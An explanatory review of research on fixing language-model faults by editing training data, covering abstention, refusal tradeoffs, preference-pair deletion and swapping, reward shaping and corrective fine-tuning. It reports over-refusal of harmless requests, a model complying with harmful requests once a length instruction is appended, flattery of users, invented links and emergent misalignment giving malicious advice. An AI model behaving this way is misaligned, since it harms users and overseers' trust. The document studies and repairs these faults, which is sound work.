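The researchers studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer, such as when artificial intelligence will take over the world. They fine-tuned four open models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, on 64,000 example conversations. They used influence functions to score each conversation by how much it should raise the probability of abstaining on 300 such questions. They then took the 1,600 examples scored as most helpful and the 1,600 scored as most harmful, each group making up 2.5% of the data. In one harmful example, a user asked whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", and the assistant confidently compared them.

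For each group, the researchers retrained the base model after deleting the examples, doubling their weight, or replacing each answer with one of 80 stock refusals. They also tried replacing the answers with stock phrases that agree to help. Every run used the training data in the same order, and they compared the results with retraining on unchanged data and with making the same changes to random examples.

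Deleting examples or doubling their weight had no reliable effect on abstention. Results differed between models and sometimes went in the wrong direction, and changing the weight or the number of examples did not help. Rewriting examples moved abstention in the intended direction in all four models, and rewriting more of them generally moved it further.

The first figure in each cell of the table is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. The second is the share of all questions on which it correctly chose whether to answer.

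| Model | Unchanged data | Random examples rewritten | Helpful examples rewritten | Harmful examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% / 63.6% | 38.5% / 63.7% | 43.0% / 63.4% | 49.0% / 63.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% / 69.1% | 47.6% / 66.3% | 56.1% / 70.6% | 63.2% / 68.5% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% / 66.8% | 47.5% / 68.6% | 62.8% / 66.7% | 49.3% / 68.2% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% / 70.1% | 50.2% / 69.5% | 59.7% / 70.2% | 63.3% / 70.0% |

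The models abstained much more often, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, so they must have refused about as many additional answerable questions as unanswerable ones. The reported figures for OLMo2-7B imply that about 45% of the test questions were unanswerable. Rewriting the harmful examples therefore added roughly 70 correct abstentions and 70 wrong ones per 1,000 questions. Luo and colleagues call the over-refusal minor and point to a better F1 score, but F1 doesn't count answerable questions that the model answers.

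The stock phrases may explain this. They fit any question, so a model trained on them learns to decline without learning what makes a question unanswerable. Still, the gains were largest for questions with unknown answers or false premises, the two main kinds used to compute the scores, so the models did not simply abstain more on everything. On questions that lacked necessary context, rewriting the selected examples often raised abstention less than rewriting random ones.

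General ability changed little. OLMo2-1B's score on school mathematics fell from 38.7% to between 36% and 37%, but rewriting random examples lowered it about as much. Its scores on three tests of common sense and science stayed within about two points of the original. Any loss therefore came from replacing 1,600 ordinary answers with stock phrases, regardless of which examples were rewritten.

Examples at both ends of the ranking tended to involve unanswerable questions, which may explain why rewriting helpful examples worked even though many of them already taught the model to abstain. Selecting examples by the size of the influence score, ignoring its sign, also worked well. The scores did not predict what deletion would do, but they were useful for finding the questions where a new answer would have the most effect. OLMo2-1B's ranking generally beat random selection when the researchers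 used it on the other three models, so a developer might be able to score the data with a small model and use those scores to choose which examples to rewrite for a large one.

### More refusals of harmful and harmless requests

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment on OLMo2-7B, using refusals of harmful requests instead of abstention. They measured the results early in fine-tuning because the data already included many safety examples that would improve the model anyway. Higher scores are better on both tests in the table. The jailbreak prompts are harmful requests worded to get around a model's safeguards. On XSTest, a model loses points for refusing harmless requests that look dangerous.

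| Change to the training data | Harmful jailbreak prompts | XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.792 | 0.516 |
| Harmful examples deleted | 0.784 | 0.516 |
| Random examples deleted | 0.763 | 0.600 |
| Helpful examples given double weight | 0.779 | 0.536 |
| Random examples rewritten as refusals | 0.795 | 0.504 |
| Harmful examples rewritten as refusals | 0.831 | 0.368 |
| Helpful examples rewritten as refusals | 0.880 | 0.252 |

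("Helpful" and "harmful" here describe an example's predicted effect on refusal, not its content.)

Deleting the harmful examples changed almost nothing. Rewriting the helpful ones raised the jailbreak score by 0.088 but halved the XSTest score. If users sent equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests like those in the two tests, the model would fail on three more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it handled safely. Most users would see fewer needless refusals than that, because XSTest consists of borderline cases. On two other benchmarks of harmful requests, where the original model already scored 0.841 and 0.937, rewriting added less than 0.02.

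The XSTest score varies a good deal by chance, since deleting random examples raised it to 0.600, but the fall to 0.252 is much larger. Refusals may not explain all of that fall. Rewriting the helpful examples with phrases that agree to help also lowered the score to 0.252, although that should make a model refuse less. This may be partly because the phrases promise help without giving any. The model trained on refusals also scored higher than the original, 0.764 against 0.644, on another set of harmless prompts from the same collection as the jailbreaks. The paper does not explain either result, so the size of the tradeoff is uncertain.

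### Deleting or swapping preference pairs

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. Ai2 (2026), which develops the OLMo models, explains that hundreds of thousands of these choices together determine which behaviours the training strengthens or suppresses.

The method used for OLMo is called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Let p₀ be the model before preference training and p the model during it. For each pair, define the margin

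m = β·[log(p(preferred) / p₀(preferred)) − log(p(rejected) / p₀(rejected))]

where β is a constant. The margin grows as the model shifts probability from the rejected answer to the preferred one. The loss is −log σ(m), with σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)), so the pair pushes the margin up with a force proportional to 1 − σ(m).

Deleting the pair removes this push. Swapping its labels, like relabelling an image, also adds a push of σ(m) in the opposite direction. At the start of training p equals p₀, so m is 0, σ(m) is 0.5, and swapping has twice the effect of deletion. Swapping's advantage over deletion grows as the model learns the pair.

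Goodfire tried both repairs on OLMo 2, which had learned to give some harmful answers during preference training. Before that training, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. Afterwards it still refused the plain request, but complied 95% of the time when the request ended with "(no more than 50 words)". Adding instructions about length or style to other harmful requests had a similar effect.

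To find the cause, the researchers collected 150 such requests and averaged the difference between the model's internal signals when it complied and when it refused. They then ranked all 378,000 training pairs by how closely the difference in signals between the preferred and rejected answers matched this average. In the highest-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with an objectionable request and the rejected answer refused it. Another language model, GPT-4o, had graded the candidate answers when Ai2 built the dataset, and it may have graded answers that followed detailed instructions higher than refusals.

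The researchers changed the data, repeated the preference training, and tested each model on 120 harmful requests with added instructions.

| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful answers | Effect on general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30,000 pairs deleted | 63% | No noticeable change in mathematics or instruction following |
| Labels of the top 30,000 pairs swapped | 78% | Slightly lower mathematics score |
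| All pairs with answers from four source models deleted | 84% | No significant change in mathematics |

After swapping, 22% of the original harmful answers remained, compared with 37% after deletion. The mathematics score fell further as the researchers swapped more pairs, probably because many of the 30,000 pairs were already labeled correctly and swapping made them wrong. According to the appendix, both repairs also made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests, although the main text says deletion did not hurt the score on this measure.

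Deleting by source reduced the fault most, but it probably also removed much more data. Twenty models wrote the answers. If they all contributed equally, about 37% of the pairs would include at least one answer from the four excluded models, compared with the 8% that the researchers deleted by rank. Different ranking methods also selected different sets of four models.

### Adjusting what each pair teaches

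A developer can also leave the text and labels alone and change how the loss treats a pair. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, a later paper from the same company, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) compare deletion with several such methods. The most successful was reward shaping, which subtracts a penalty from the reward for an answer:

new reward = old reward − λ·s

Here s measures how strongly the answer expresses an unwanted concept, such as compliance with harmful requests, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

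For preference pairs, one way to apply this idea is to add λ times the difference in s between the preferred and rejected answers to the margin m inside the loss. Suppose m is 0, so the pair's push is 0.5. If the preferred answer complies with a harmful request and the rejected one refuses, the added term might be 2. The push then falls to 1 − σ(2), or 0.12, because the concept already accounts for most of the preference. If the preferred answer refuses and the rejected one complies, the term is −2 and the push rises to 0.88. Reward shaping can therefore reduce the effect of bad examples and increase the effect of good ones, while deletion can only remove an example's effect.

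Bhalla and colleagues tested the methods on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Preference training had made all four models less likely to refuse harmful requests. Reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased those refusals without also increasing refusals of harmless requests, and it kept much of the general ability gained from preference training. Developers could raise λ to increase refusals further if they were willing to give up more general ability.

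The methods did worse on four narrow behaviours in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model: flattering users who ask pseudo-profound physics questions, writing a distasteful kind of fan fiction, recognising which benchmark a question came from, and inventing web links in answers about sensitive subjects. The best method for each behaviour reduced it on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant, and it did not bring their rate back down to the level before preference training.

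The fan fiction persisted after the researchers deleted the matching preference pairs. They found many more examples of it in the earlier supervised fine-tuning data, and suspect that other fiction in the preference data kept strengthening what the model had learned there. Flattery in general was already common before preference training. Reward shaping brought it back to roughly that level, but stronger shaping lowered general ability without reducing flattery further. In both cases, the cause lay earlier in training than the preference data. Goodfire proposes rewriting selected data as one way to fix the faults these methods could not, but has not yet published results.

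### Corrective fine-tuning after the damage

All of these repairs repeat a stage of training. Fine-tuning the faulty model on a small number of good examples takes much less computation, and it can work surprisingly well against emergent misalignment, which Rosser and Lee had produced with risky financial advice.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's experiments with a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model gave malicious or illegal advice in reply to some of 44 unrelated questions. After 35 more training steps on secure code, with four examples per step (140 in total, though the paper gives 120), only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. The same amount of training on correct health advice lowered the rate to 0.5%. None of the 44 questions was about code, so the repair with secure code generalised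 well beyond its training examples. The health advice was closer to the test questions, ten of which were about health.

The researchers propose that the model had learned various characters from its pretraining text, including malicious ones, and that insecure code made a malicious character more active while good examples in almost any area made it less active. They identified an internal signal for a "toxic persona". Amplifying it made the original model misaligned, and reducing it suppressed misalignment in the faulty models. A short correction can fix many bad answers at once if they share a single cause, but confusion between 1s and 7s has no such shared cause.

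Wang and colleagues also tracked a wider range of bad behaviours, including hallucination and code vulnerabilities. All of them became less common as the model trained on secure code, but some took far longer than 35 steps to return to normal, and some had not fully done so after 180. The model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code, and its toxic-persona signal remained above the original level. Health advice had apparently suppressed the wider misbehaviour without undoing much of what the model had learned from insecure code. These are all measures of bad behaviour, so we cannot tell from them whether the correction weakened the model's mathematics or general knowledge.

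The researchers also varied the share of bad examples in the original fine-tuning data, which indicates how much of the bad data a developer would have to delete. Misalignment on the 44 questions appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but for code it took 75%. The toxic-persona signal rose with as little as 5% bad data, while the misalignment score was still zero. If a developer deleted most of the bad examples, the model could therefore pass the behavioural test with some of the cause still present.

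Like other fine-tuning on failures, this method leaves the bad examples in the training set for the next full retrain. Wang and colleagues warn that their results apply to this type of misalignment and that light fine-tuning may not fix other kinds.

### How rewriting resembles a combined repair

Changing the answer to prompt x from y to y′ changes the training objective by

log p(y′ | x) − log p(y | x)

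Combined repair changes it by log p(Q | θ) − log p(C | θ), where Q is the set of query failures with their correct answers and C is the set of harmful examples. Both changes remove something the model had learned and teach it something new.

However, rewriting adds new answers to the training prompts, not to the inputs that the model got wrong. Luo and colleagues used their 300 unanswerable questions to score the training data, as in deletion repair, and never trained on them. They also replaced each removed answer with exactly one new answer, so they could not vary removal and addition separately. Because they retrained from the base model with 62,400 unchanged examples, their results provide little evidence about how many correct predictions a finished model would lose if developers fine-tuned it on its failures.

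The experiments also suggest that deleting old answers and adding new ones matter to different degrees in different cases. In the abstention experiment, deleting the old answers had no reliable effect, and rewriting helped even when the old answers were already good, so most of the benefit probably came from the new answers. In OLMo 2's preference data, deletion alone produced an improvement of 63 percentage points, compared with 78 for swapping. Those pairs had directly taught the model to comply with harmful requests, whereas a model may fail to abstain mainly because it has seen too few examples of abstaining.

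To separate the effect of deleting the old answers from that of adding new ones, researchers could add the 1,600 new answers without removing the old ones. If this worked as well as replacing them, deletion would have contributed nothing. To test failure fine-tuning, they could train the finished model on half of the 300 scoring questions, for which Luo and colleagues already have suitable answers, and test it on the other half. Doing this both with and without deleting the harmful examples would repeat, with a language model, the comparison that Tanno and colleagues made on images.
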